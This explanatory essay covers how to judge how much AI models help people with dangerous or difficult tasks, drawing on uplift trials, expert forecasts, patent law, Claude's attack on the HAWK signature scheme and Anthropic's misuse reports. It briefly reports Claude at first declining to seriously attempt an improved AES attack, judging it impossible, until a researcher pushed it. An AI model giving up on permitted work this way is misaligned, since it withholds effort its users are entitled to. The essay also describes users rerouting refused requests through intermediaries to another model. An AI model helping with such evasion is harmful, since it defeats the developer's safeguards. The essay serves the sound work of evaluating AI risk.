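Graders of the Mythos 5.2 exercise estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. If 16 hours is two working days, that is about seven and a half times as long. Anthropic could test this estimate, unlike a grade of 2 or 3, by giving a few teams 15 days and no model. Until someone does, it isn't clear whether the estimate is too high or too low. Experts tend to underestimate how long beginners take, but these participants included specialists, and the graders may have counted work that a competent team would have skipped.

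A large time saving also doesn't make a plan dangerous. The model helped people produce plans much faster, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so graders didn't expect the plans to work.

Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold for novel weapons, but asked what number would have changed Anthropic's mind. An earlier commentary, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, complained that these evaluations had drifted from formal tests to "vibe checks" because models keep passing the formal tests. Anthropic acknowledged some of the difficulty when it called its June 2026 finding on Claude Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models.

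Later findings rely on earlier ones. Part of the case in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 was that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of its weaknesses. This argument is reasonable for one release, but over many releases it has the same problem as any moving baseline. If hindsight affected the first judgment in the series, the later ones inherit the error.

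### OpenAI's tests and the older trials

OpenAI relies more on tests of the model alone. Its *GPT-5.5* system card (April 2026) describes targeted red teaming of the model's biology capabilities. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), for a biology model released in June, lists open-ended questions about laboratory protocols among its tests of biological risk. These methods don't measure what a person gains from using the model, so they don't need a control group.

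OpenAI ran a controlled trial in 2024, in which students and biologists with PhDs were slightly more accurate with GPT-4, but the difference was not statistically significant. The research institute RAND also published a trial that year, using models from the summer of 2023. As Gupta and colleagues summarise it, 15 teams planned biological attacks with or without a model, and the plans showed no significant difference in viability (p = 0.64). Even if RAND had divided the teams as evenly as possible, it could have reliably detected only a very large difference, of about one and a half standard deviations or more. Both trials are useful as history and as early examples of controlled designs, but they don't show what people can do with the models of late 2026.

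### Forecasts of the laboratory trial

When an expert gives a novice's plan a 10% chance of success, nobody finds out whether the expert was right. The laboratory trial offered a rare chance to check such estimates. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran before the results were known. The survey asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) what share of novices would complete all three core tasks.

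| | Without a model | With a model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% | 8 points |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 points |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The biosecurity experts' medians lay between those of the other two groups. The differences in the last column are only a rough guide to how much uplift people expected, because the difference between two medians isn't necessarily the median difference.

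At least half the virologists thought that 30% or more of the novices would succeed without a model, over four times the actual rate. The curse of knowledge would produce this kind of overestimate. Experts with similar knowledge also supply the probabilities when plans are graded in studies like Amazon's. A virologist who overestimates what novices can do in a laboratory will probably also overestimate the chance that a novice could carry out a written plan.

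The virologists overestimated the success rate of the group with models by 35 points, compared with 23 for the control group. The two errors partly cancelled out, so their medians imply an uplift of ten points, close to the superforecasters' eight, even though the two baseline forecasts differed by 22 points. In relative terms, though, the virologists expected a model to raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters expected it to double the rate.

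The experts overestimated the baseline, as research on hindsight and the curse of knowledge would suggest. They didn't underestimate the uplift, though, because they were also too optimistic about what novices could do with a chatbot. The main worry about expert judgment, that it makes real help look unnecessary, therefore didn't come true in this case. A company that had relied on the median forecast would have expected an uplift of 15 points and been too cautious.

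The ranking of the groups is less certain than it looks in the table. With only 17 virologists, the difference between their forecasts and everyone else's was not significant for either the control group (p = 0.18) or the group with models (p = 0.065). The superforecasters' forecasts did not differ significantly from those of the two expert groups combined. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasts, the three groups kept the same order more than 75% of the time, which is some evidence for the ranking, but the order could still be due to chance.

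Parry and colleagues also scored everyone on 12 questions about the trial. The 15 most accurate people were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. If accuracy were unrelated to group, there would be about a 1.5% chance that none of the 17 virologists made the top 15. But that calculation deserves limited weight, because the reason for making it is that no virologists were on the list. The questions also concerned a single trial in which novices did badly, so someone who always guesses low would have scored well, but would do poorly on a task that most novices can manage. To find out who understands what novices can do, researchers would have to collect forecasts for easy tasks as well as hard ones.

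### Recorded forecasts and claims of foresight

The popular explanation for the trial's result is that laboratory work takes practice a chatbot can't supply. People who accept this explanation may feel that the result was obvious all along and misremember what they had expected.

The recorded forecasts show that the result wasn't obvious in advance. The median forecaster expected models to more than double the success rate. Even the virologists, who know how much practice laboratory work takes, expected models to help. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR, says the result surprised most of the experts and superforecasters and calls the recorded predictions "a very useful reference point". Without them, the claim that the result was surprising would rest on the memory of someone who already knew it.

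The record can also settle arguments about the next trial. After learning the result, forecasters gave a median prediction that 7% of the group with models would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If a new trial finds that 25% of novices succeed with a current model, forecasters will not have expected it, even if it was bound to happen as models improved, as some people will say. Parry and colleagues wonder whether the forecasts will prove too low, since models have improved on written tests faster than most forecasters expected.

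Those later forecasts agree suspiciously well. The middle half of the forecasters put the 2026 figure between 6% and 7.5%, although the original result of four successes among 77 people is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 13%. The 65 forecasters who answered this second survey had seen each other's earlier answers as well as the result, so their opinions were not independent. Forecasts record what people think more accurately if each person answers alone before seeing the others' answers.

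The survey also asked forecasters how future results would change their estimates of risk. Their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%. They said they would raise this to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with a model and 5% without. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the actual result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

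Answers like these make it harder for people to reinterpret a result they don't like. Someone who says beforehand that a fivefold gain would double the risk can't easily dismiss such a gain later as meaningless. A company could also record, before a trial, which result would lead it to add safeguards. This would answer Mowshowitz's question about what number would have mattered.

Recorded forecasts can still mislead if people choose among them after the result is known. With 77 forecasters, somebody will usually have come close whatever the result, so one close forecast doesn't show that the answer was knowable. That judgment should rest on all the forecasts, including the wrong ones.

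## Evidence from the record: earlier failures, long-felt need and real cases

Recorded forecasts show what people expected before they learned a result. A record of what people tried can be better evidence, because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what people could have done. If twenty competent people worked on a problem for years without solving it, an expert who now calls the solution obvious needs to explain why they all missed it.

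Patent lawyers call such facts secondary considerations. Some date from before the invention. People may have wanted a solution for years (long-felt need) or tried and failed to find one (failure of others), and experts may have doubted that the idea could work (expert scepticism). Others appear only once the invention exists. It may sell well or work better than anyone expected (unexpected results), or competitors may copy it. All of these suggest the invention wasn't obvious. Near-simultaneous discovery suggests the opposite, because if three people independently reach the same solution in the same year, an ordinary practitioner could probably have reached it too.

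In *Graham*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that this evidence could help judges guard against hindsight. Lunney and Johnson object that much of it is itself hindsight, noting that Federal Circuit judges sometimes forbid hindsight in one sentence and rely on an invention's later sales in the next. Their objection is fair for sales and copying, which happen after people have seen the invention. It doesn't apply to failed attempts and written complaints from before the invention, because the people who made them didn't know the solution.

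### The link to the invention

Secondary considerations count only if they have a link, or nexus, to the invention. Suppose a company sells ten million phones with a patented hinge. If customers bought them for the camera or the brand, the sales don't show that anyone wanted a better hinge, let alone that other designers had failed to make one. Similarly, if earlier designers gave up because the right metal was too expensive, their failures don't show that the shape of the hinge was hard to think of.

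*Schenck v. Singer Manuf'g Co*, an 1897 Second Circuit case about sewing machines, shows what good evidence looks like. A pedal under the table drove these machines through a wheel on a shaft, and manufacturers had never found a good way to hold the shaft. Some ran it from one table leg to the other, some fixed it to one leg, and one inventor hung it between a leg and the table top. The shafts sagged, jammed or shook. A patent granted in 1880 solved this by resting one end of a short shaft on a leg and the other on a brace between the legs.

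Singer's machines already had braces of almost the same shape, but only to strengthen the frame. The judges admitted that the change now looked "very simple", but upheld the patent because the industry's "great army of mechanics" had not thought of it in 20 years. Other inventors had patented many improvements that fell short. One of them, who applied while this application was pending, was still complaining about friction and wear in the usual design.

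The judges also noted that Singer had put the new bearing in more than nine million machines. Singer had used the old bearing from 1865 to 1879 and then replaced it, so its engineers must have thought the new one was better. The sales figure alone would prove little, because few people choose a sewing machine for its bearing.

The figure of 20 years is high, though, because it counts from a patent of 1864. The patents that showed a braced table and a short shaft with two supports date from 1872, so the parts had been public for about eight years.

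### When failures prove little

Years without a solution may mean only that nobody looked for one. Manufacturers may have been content with a cheap part that wore out, or the price of a material may have fallen just before the invention. Sales are even weaker evidence. They count against obviousness only if customers wanted the invention rather than something else about the product, and competitors knew this, tried to supply it, and failed because they didn't think of the solution.

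Even real failures may be irrelevant. In a case about pretzel cutters patented in 1883, the U.S. Supreme Court decided that making a pretzel-shaped die took no invention, since anyone could use a pretzel as the pattern. Earlier failures to build a pretzel-cutting machine didn't change the justices' minds.

*Graham* also set a rule about when earlier failures count. Alongside the plow case, the U.S. Supreme Court considered a patent on a cap for spray bottles, which manufacturers had struggled to ship without leaks. The Court found that another patent, published in 1953, had made the solution apparent, so failures before that date no longer mattered. It also thought it irrelevant that nobody seemed to have looked up the 1953 patent. An uplift evaluator should likewise discount failures that came before a document made the answer apparent, but should also consider whether people would have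 found that document, because they can't use it otherwise.

Failed attempts are also stronger evidence that a task is hard when they differed from one another. Suppose a task is equally likely to be fairly hard, with a 30% chance of success per serious attempt, or very hard, with a 2% chance. If ten people try independently and all fail, the chance that the task is only fairly hard drops from 50% to about 3%. But if all ten followed the same approach, so that they were bound to succeed or fail together, their failures count as one, and the chance drops only to about 42%. If nobody tried, it stays at 50%.

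### Which factors work for uplift

Most of these factors have a counterpart in uplift evaluations, though some are much weaker than in a patent case.

| Patent evidence | Counterpart for uplift | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Failure of others | People with the stated skills tried the task without the model and failed | Strong, if they tried seriously and had similar tools |
| Long-felt need | People had good reason to want the answer before the model gave it | Weak without evidence that they also tried |
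| Expert scepticism | Experts doubted the approach in writing beforehand | Useful, if the doubt concerned the step that the model supplied |
| Unexpected results | The approach worked better than experts had predicted | Useful, if they recorded their predictions |
| Copying | Specialists drop their own method for the model's | Weak, because a good answer may still have been easy to find |
| Commercial success | None | None |
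| Near-simultaneous discovery | Someone reaches the same answer without the model at about the same time | Strong evidence of low uplift, if that person worked independently |

Commercial success doesn't show that a model gives uplift on a dangerous task, because people pay for a chatbot that is cheap, quick or good at writing emails. An unreleased model may add a great deal to a particular dangerous task where a model with a hundred million subscribers adds nothing.

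Failure of others is the most useful factor, but attackers rarely publish their failures. The historical plots that Amazon used for its cut-offs are an exception. A failed plot, though, is relevant to a model's uplift only if the attackers lacked something a model could supply. If the police arrested them or they couldn't get the material, better instructions might not have helped.

The record is much fuller in fields where specialists compete openly and publish their near misses. Cryptography is one of them.

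### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving that a message comes from its sender. Its designers wanted it to withstand attacks by quantum computers, and by May 2026 it had reached the third round of a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a much faster way to recover HAWK's secret keys.

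A HAWK key starts from a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. The user publishes a disguised version of the lattice and keeps secret the transformation that removes the disguise. The lattice has symmetries that move its points but leave the pattern unchanged, just as a square looks the same after a quarter turn. In *HAWK*, van Gent and Pulles (2025) showed that an attacker who knew a symmetry other than a few trivial ones could halve the size of the problem, and with it the number of bits of security, but they didn't say how to find one.

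Claude found a way to recover the missing symmetry, and Straznickas and Weis set out the steps in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*. The attack uses the public key to construct a second, smaller lattice whose shortest vectors reveal the symmetry. An algorithm that HAWK's co-designer Léo Ducas had already published finds those vectors. Van Gent and Pulles's method then turns the symmetry into a working key.

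The attack lowers the estimated number of operations needed to recover a HAWK-512 key from 2¹⁵⁰ to at most 2¹⁰⁸. A less rigorous estimate in the same paper is about 2⁸¹, which is closer to Anthropic's description of the attack as halving the key strength. Both numbers are far too large for a practical attack. But on a smaller version of HAWK that the designers had published as a challenge, the attack takes about three hours and 42 minutes on one 96-core server, according to The Hacker News (2026).

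The designers withdrew HAWK from the competition the next day. Longer keys would restore its security but make it too inefficient to compete.

### How hard specialists had looked

HAWK had been public since December 2022 and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In its May 2026 status report, NIST said that known techniques for this type of problem "currently appear inapplicable" to HAWK's number system, and asked researchers to keep looking. Specialists also had a reason to look for an attack, because breaking a leading candidate would have earned them recognition.

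Ducas says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks on HAWK "came very close". In June 2026, *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026) proposed an attack that would have broken the scheme completely if four assumptions held. Within five days, the researchers acknowledged that one assumption was insufficient. Another of the group's results might have reduced the problem to about twice the dimension that Claude reached, according to group member Cong Ling, whom Saarinen quotes in *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026). Ling concluded that AI had "outpaced" the group both times.

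This is good evidence that the attack wasn't obvious, and it has the required link, because these people were attacking the same scheme. But it is weaker than "two years of expert review" suggests.

The earlier failed attempts were similar. Straznickas and Weis report that earlier attacks on this type of problem all relied on complex conjugation, a standard symmetry of the number system, and that they know of none that used the other symmetry their own attack needed. If several teams overlook the same option, their failures are closer to one failed attempt than to several independent ones.

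The relevant period is also shorter. By the reasoning in the spray-bottle case, failures before May 2025 are weak evidence, because van Gent and Pulles hadn't yet shown what a new symmetry could do. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June 2026, so specialists had about 13 months with all the important pieces.

Nobody has published how many hours they spent on it in those months. In *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), a discussion on NIST's mailing list, John Preuß Mattsson quotes the agency as saying that HAWK rested on "relatively novel security assumptions". Fewer people have usually worked on a new problem than on an old one.

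### "Only one modest step missing"

After the announcement, specialists emphasised how close they had been. Leiden University reports that van Gent, looking back, believes only one modest step was missing. Saarinen says that HAWK's designers already knew most of the ingredients.

Both may be right, but neither remark shows how likely anyone was to take that step. The Singer bearing was also one modest step from what was already on the factory floor. In 2025, van Gent and Pulles wrote that their work did not affect HAWK's security, though it opened a new line of attack that might be interesting in theory. Their statement is better evidence of how things looked at the time, because they wrote it before anyone knew the line of attack would succeed.

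The model's own work shows how easy the step was to miss. Anthropic reports that one AI agent investigated the key idea and rejected it as infeasible before a second agent made it work. A human specialist could have had the same idea in 2025 and dropped it after an afternoon's work.

Leiden University also reports that a human reached similar results later the same week. If this person worked independently, their result would be the best evidence that specialists didn't need the model. But if they had read the announcement, they knew an attack existed and possibly which symmetry it used. Ducas says the final step is often easier "because you know where you want to go". An evaluator would want notes dated before 28 July to count the result as near-simultaneous discovery.

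### Sixty hours against two years

Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model usage. Those 60 hours aren't comparable to HAWK's two years of review, because several agents worked in parallel and few reviewers can have worked on HAWK full-time for two years.

Money is a fairer basis for comparison. If a specialist costs $200,000 a year, including overheads, $100,000 buys six months of work. The baseline is then the chance that a specialist would have found the attack in six months, starting from what was known in mid-2026.

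Suppose specialists had already spent three person-years on the problem since May 2025 without success. At 95% confidence, the discovery rate could still be as high as one per person-year, which would give a 39% chance of a discovery in six months. If they had spent ten person-years, the upper limit on that chance would fall to 14%. Using the record to narrow the baseline further requires an estimate of how hard people had looked.

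The success rate with the model is also uncertain, because one success in one attempt is compatible with a true rate as low as 5%. The $100,000 covers only the project that worked. If researchers had also spent $100,000 on each of nine other schemes and found nothing, the one discovery would have cost $1 million.

The answer also depends on whose uplift we mean. The researcher who ran the project had a background in theoretical computer science but was not a lattice expert, and mostly advised on things like keeping track of ideas and choosing software. This person would almost certainly not have found the attack alone in 60 hours, so their uplift was roughly the model's whole success rate. The uplift would have been smaller for van Gent or Ducas. For the field, the model probably brought forward a discovery that specialists would have made eventually.

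By 2026, the specialists were also using AI. Saarinen tested the flawed June attack with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, using perhaps a few hundred prompts over 48 hours. The record of what specialists achieved that summer therefore partly reflects their use of slightly older models.

### Re-tests that start from the answer

After a model makes a discovery, people often ask whether an older or cheaper tool could have made it too. They commonly check by giving that tool the faulty piece of code, or the key equation, and seeing whether it finds the problem. If it does, they may conclude that the new model added little.

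An older tool that can recognize a flaw when shown the right function may still be unlikely to find it unaided, because most of the difficulty may be in knowing where to look. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and one of them contains a serious flaw. An older tool reports the flaw 90% of the time when given that function, but it also reports flaws in 20% of harmless functions, so a search of the whole program produces about 2,000 false alarms. A user who has time to check only 100 alarms, picked at random, has about a 4.5% chance of finding the real flaw.

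The attack on HAWK shows the same gap between checking a result and finding it. According to Qtonic Quantum (2026), a cryptographer confirmed the attack within about five hours of its public release. This doesn't show that the same cryptographer could have discovered it in that time.

A re-test can give away more or less of the answer, and what a success proves depends on how much.

| What the older tool receives | What a success shows |
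|---|---|
| HAWK's specification and the literature up to May 2026 | The tool could have found the attack |
| The same, plus the news that an attack exists | It could have found the attack if someone had told it to persist |
| A hint to look for a new symmetry | It can finish the work once someone has chosen the direction |
| The symmetry itself | It can do the remaining mathematics |
| The whole attack | It can check a proof |

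Even the news that someone has found an attack can matter a great deal, because it gives an AI model less reason to give up. In a second project, Anthropic asked Claude to improve on the best attacks against a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. At first, Claude wouldn't seriously try, because it considered improvement impossible. It found a better attack only after a researcher had repeatedly told it not to settle for easy targets.

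The older tool must also not have learned the answer in training, which rules out any model trained on text from after the announcement. The tester must report every run, because one success in a hundred attempts is very different from one in two.

Re-testing an older tool with knowledge of the answer is still useful if the tool fails. If it can't recognise a flaw when given only the ten lines of code that contain it, it is very unlikely to have found the flaw in a million lines.

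### Judging uplift after misuse

When someone misuses a model, the developer often has the conversation itself, a record that no laboratory trial can provide. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for biology that could support weapons development. Two involved research that might make viruses more dangerous, one a grant application on how viruses evade the immune system, and two the study or redesign of venoms and toxins. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

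In one of the virus cases, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two of Anthropic's weaker models over several weeks. After reading the exchanges, Anthropic estimated that the uplift was "primarily clerical assistance in data analysis, study ideation and design". The description is puzzling, because study ideation and design aren't normally clerical work. The estimate also rests partly on Anthropic's view that these models can't do expert-level biology. That may be true, but a model below expert level can still help an expert considerably.

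The conversations show what the researcher received, but not what they would have done without Claude. To support the word "clerical", Anthropic would need evidence such as the researcher's earlier study plans, the time those plans took, and which of Claude's suggestions changed the later plans. If the researcher had already chosen the experiments and used Claude to tidy the text, the estimate would be convincing.

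The grant application is similarly hard to judge. Claude Opus 5 drafted all of it for a user in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. This probably saved a lot of time, but the laboratory already had facilities for dangerous viruses, and its scientists might have written an equally good application themselves in a month. Their earlier applications would help show whether the model improved the science or only saved time.

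Anthropic says that these cases are evidence of state-linked research programmes that evade its controls, not of imminent biological threats "currently uplifted by Claude". Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes the biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz, who thinks that the cases can't establish even a link to a weapons programme. He would look at the researchers' publications, funding and institutions, and at other signs of an active programme. That evidence concerns what the scientists intended, not how much the model helped them.

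The scientists' efforts to get around Anthropic's regional blocks are the nearest thing to commercial success in these cases. People who use false accounts and intermediaries to reach a model presumably find it useful. But an expert whom Gounder quotes anonymously notes that legitimate researchers would do the same if they wanted the tools their colleagues abroad have. In one case, the intermediary rerouted requests that Claude would refuse, sending them to a competitor's model. If that model answered them well, blocking Claude alone made little difference to those users.

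Judgments after misuse can also exaggerate uplift. In the same report's section on cyberattacks, Anthropic says that lone operators ran campaigns that a year earlier "would have required many skilled operators". Investigators could check this claim about the baseline against the size and staffing of earlier campaigns. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, so we can't infer from them how much the model helps a typical attacker.

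### "The information was already public"

Developers sometimes respond to misuse by saying the user could have found the same information elsewhere. In January 2025, after a man who had used ChatGPT in his planning blew up a truck outside a Las Vegas hotel, OpenAI said the chatbot had given him information already available on the internet.

Such a statement may matter legally where a law excludes public information, but it doesn't establish that uplift was low. To show low uplift, a developer should first produce the source and prove that it was online before the conversation. The source should contain the same answer in usable form, not scattered across several pages. If the model also corrected the user's mistakes, the developer has to show where else the user could have got those corrections.

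The developer then has to show that this person would probably have found the source. An employee who has the model's answer can search for its exact wording and find a matching page in seconds, but this is another re-test that starts from the answer. In a fairer test, people who know about as much as the user would get the original question, without the model's reply, and a search engine limited to pages from before the conversation. If the question is dangerous, researchers would have to substitute a harmless one of similar difficulty.

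The user's search history may be the best evidence, though investigators are more likely to have it than the developer is. Someone who had saved the relevant page before opening the chatbot probably gained little from being told the same thing. But if a user had searched for three evenings without success and then got the answer from the chatbot in a minute, it would be hard to argue that they didn't need the chatbot's help.

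## A procedure for judging uplift

Many of the errors described so far come from making judgments in the wrong order. For example, an expert reads the model's answer and then estimates the baseline, or a company looks at its results and then decides what would have been worrying. In the procedure below, evaluators make each judgment before they learn anything that could distort it. Nobody has tested the whole procedure, and some parts have better support than others.

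| Step | Error it guards against | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the person, skill, tools, time and date | Assuming a more capable person once the answer looks simple | Legal: the skilled person and the date rule |
| 2. Write the threshold and decision rule | Choosing a pass mark to suit the result | Only plausible for uplift, though standard in medical trials |
| 3. Record forecasts | Believing afterwards that the result was obvious | Experimental: people misremember their own forecasts |
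| 4. Measure a control group where possible | Guessing the baseline | Experimental: virologists' median forecast was over four times the measured rate |
| 5. Otherwise, question a panel by staged disclosure | Estimating the baseline with the answer in view | Legal, plus experiments in which it changed people's answers |
| 6. Grade blind | Marking work up or down because a model helped | Experimental, but mostly from other fields |
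| 7. Collect evidence from the record | Relying only on people who know the answer | Legal: failed attempts and similar evidence |
| 8. Explain the result last | Accepting a convenient explanation | Experimental, but mixed |

"Legal" support means that courts or judges have found a practice useful, not that anyone has shown it leads to correct answers.

### Before anyone sees a result

The description of the person should be precise enough for a recruiter to use. Gupta and colleagues set minimum and maximum qualifications for each weapon category. In biology, participants needed at least one college course in a subject such as microbiology, but could not have a degree in the life sciences. The description should also list the tools, including any older AI models, and give the baseline date.

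A decision rule has to cover uncertain results. "Add safeguards if uplift reaches 20 points" is incomplete, because a trial produces a range of plausible values. The company could act if the best estimate is at least 20, if the whole range is above 20, or if any of the range is 20 or higher. The last rule is the most cautious. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested asking experts and decision-makers, before the study starts, how well the test task represents the real danger.

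Written forecasts protect against the feeling that any result was obvious. Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms* describes how the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld tricked his readers in 1949. Research on American soldiers had found that men from cities were in better spirits than men from the countryside. In his review of it, Lazarsfeld first reported the opposite, explaining that rural men were more used to hardship, and then revealed the real finding.

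*Predict science to improve science* (DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt, 2019) recommends comparing a result with the average expert forecast instead of with zero. A trial that finds no gain is informative if most experts expected a large one. The average is also safer to rely on than any single opinion. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed 66 projects with known results and found that forecasters overestimated effects, although their average forecast predicted the actual effects quite well. Expertise in the field didn't improve accuracy, and people who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate. These were social science projects, so the pattern may not hold in virology, but a company has little reason to give extra weight to the most confident forecasters.

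### Measuring the baseline or asking for it

If a control group is possible, nobody should be able to influence who joins it. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, an independent statistician assigned participants using random numbers that NIST publishes continuously. The researchers had registered in advance which times they would take the numbers from, so nobody could keep redrawing the groups until they got the ones they wanted.

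Vaccaro and colleagues also want researchers to test the model alone on the same tasks. This takes little effort and shows whether users improve on the model's answers, pass them on unchanged, or make them worse.

If a control group isn't possible, a panel of experts can estimate the baseline before seeing the model's output. Each expert first sketches their own approach to the task and notes whether they solved it, then describes what the specified person would know and could find. Whoever collects the panel's background documents must not have seen the model's answer either, because the choice of documents could reveal it.

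Working alone, each expert then estimates how many out of 100 such people would succeed by any route, and writes down two ways a capable person might fail. They see the model's output only after doing both. They may then give a second estimate, but it doesn't replace the first.

Suppose the panel's average estimate rises from 20% to 50% after the experts read the output. The output may have revealed an easy route that they had overlooked. If so, 50% could be closer to the truth. Otherwise, the rise is probably due to hindsight. The company should use the first estimate unless the experts can explain how an ordinary person would have found that route and name a source that was available at the time.

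It also helps to include a few harmless tasks with measured baselines. If the panel estimates 50% for a task that 20% of people solved, its other estimates are probably also too high.

### Grading, the record and the explanation

The graders should be different people from the panel. They should receive work from both groups in random order, with no sign of who used the model. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends setting a minimum level of grader agreement in advance, such as 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. If agreement is lower than that, the company should fix the marking scheme before interpreting the grades.

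Someone then searches the record for evidence such as failed attempts and independent discoveries. They should look equally hard for evidence for and against uplift, and record the date of every item.

Explaining the result is the last step, but researchers should list the possible explanations at the start. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends that they write down how they expect the model to help, how it might fail to help, and what they would observe in each case.

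### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. A theatre's booking program occasionally sells the same seat twice. Forty professional programmers each have one day and a search engine to fix the fault. Twenty of them, chosen at random, also have a new AI model. A programmer succeeds if the repaired program passes an automatic test. The company has decided that an uplift of 20 percentage points would matter.

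Three of the 20 programmers without the model succeed (15%), compared with 12 of the 20 with it (60%). The measured uplift is 45 percentage points.

A panel of experienced programmers then reads the solution, which changes a single line, and estimates that 70% of programmers would have found it unaided. That is higher than the success rate of the people who had the model, so the panel's baseline implies no uplift.

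The groups are small, so the measured uplift is uncertain. The usual formula for its standard error gives:

√(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 20 + 0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.136

The 95% confidence interval is 1.96 standard errors on either side of 45 points, or about 18 to 72 points. Newcombe's method, which is better suited to small groups, gives 15 to 66 points. The company would therefore add safeguards if its rule depended on the best estimate, but not if it required the whole interval to be above 20 points.

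The trial is still large enough to show that the panel was wrong. If 70% of such programmers could fix the fault unaided, the chance of three or fewer successes among 20 would be less than one in a million.

The panel could object that the comparison is unfair. Its members knew that changing the program would fix the fault, and that knowledge can help people who are still working on a problem. Without it, some people in the control group may have given up because they blamed the payment company's software.

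To find out how much it helps, the company gives the task to 20 more programmers, who work without the model, and tells them only that somebody has fixed the fault by changing the program. Six of them succeed.

| Group | Successes | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 3 of 20 | 15% | 3% to 38% |
| No model, but told that a solution exists | 6 of 20 | 30% | 12% to 54% |
| Model | 12 of 20 | 60% | 36% to 81% |

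The panel's estimate of 70% is 55 points above the measured baseline of 15%. Knowing that a solution exists seems to account for about 15 of those points. The other 40 are an error that presumably comes from knowing the solution itself or from the panel's greater experience. The 15-point figure is rough, and the difference between 15% and 30% could easily be chance. But the panel's estimate is above the whole interval for people who knew that the problem was solvable, so that knowledge can't fully explain the gap.

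The extra group also helps explain the uplift. People with the model did 30 points better than people who knew only that a solution existed. Some of the remaining 15 points may come from encouragement, because someone whose chatbot confidently suggests a cause may keep trying longer. Any such gain still counts as uplift, but it would disappear once everybody knew the fault could be fixed.

The conclusion would be different if 14 of the 20 had succeeded. The panel would have been right about programmers who know that a solution exists, and that knowledge alone would have helped people about as much as the model did.

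If no more programmers are available, the company can split the panel, showing half of its members the solution and telling the rest only that one exists. If those who read the solution estimate 70% and the others estimate 35%, reading it added 35 points to the estimate. But without a control group, the company wouldn't know which half was closer to the truth.

### How published guidance would treat the example

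Published guidance differs on whether this result is strong enough. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small groups, gives a p-value of 0.008, which means that a difference at least this large would arise by chance 0.8% of the time if the model had no effect. The result is significant by the usual 5% standard. It narrowly misses the stricter 0.5% standard that *Principles and Guidelines* recommends for new claims about AI, on the grounds that mistakes in a young field can set bad precedents.

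The theatre result might also fail under the Bonferroni correction that Gupta and colleagues used, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. It would fail if it were one of seven or more comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such strict corrections can hide real risks, and want researchers to report p-values with and without them.

These choices greatly affect how large a trial must be. The table shows the approximate number of people needed in each group if a model raises success from 10% to 25%.

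| Significance standard | 80% chance of detecting the rise | 95% chance of detecting the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 165 |
| 0.5% | 170 | 250 |

Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the 95% chance at the 5% standard. But a lenient standard produces false alarms when researchers test many outcomes. With 20 independent outcomes and no real uplift, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% standard is 64%. Choosing one main outcome in advance is better, as *Principles and Guidelines* also recommends. The company can then use the ordinary 5% standard for that outcome and treat the others as clues.

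In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue that formal hypothesis tests don't make sense here because people vary too much and uplift is too hard to measure. They prefer a detailed description of what people did at each stage, including the number and type of mistakes.

Their argument comes from a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five people with ChatGPT completed the work on their first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. Final tests found the protein in samples from three people with ChatGPT and two without. The gap was 40 percentage points on the first attempt and 20 on the other two measures. Even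 the 40-point gap is compatible with anything from a loss of about 16 points to a gain of about 73.

The observations were more useful. While preparing the study, the researchers noticed that a version of ChatGPT with video kept telling volunteers to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. A count of successes wouldn't have revealed this, just as it didn't reveal the wrong choices of DNA fragments in the larger laboratory trial.

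But description can't replace numbers in a release decision. Romero-Severson and colleagues say that uplift studies don't currently feed into "go/no-go" decisions that need a single answer. Company thresholds do require one, because they determine whether a model gets stronger safeguards. A vivid account of ten people can't show whether uplift is zero or 40 points. Researchers should use numbers to make the decision, and descriptions to work out why the model helped and which safeguards might prevent that help.

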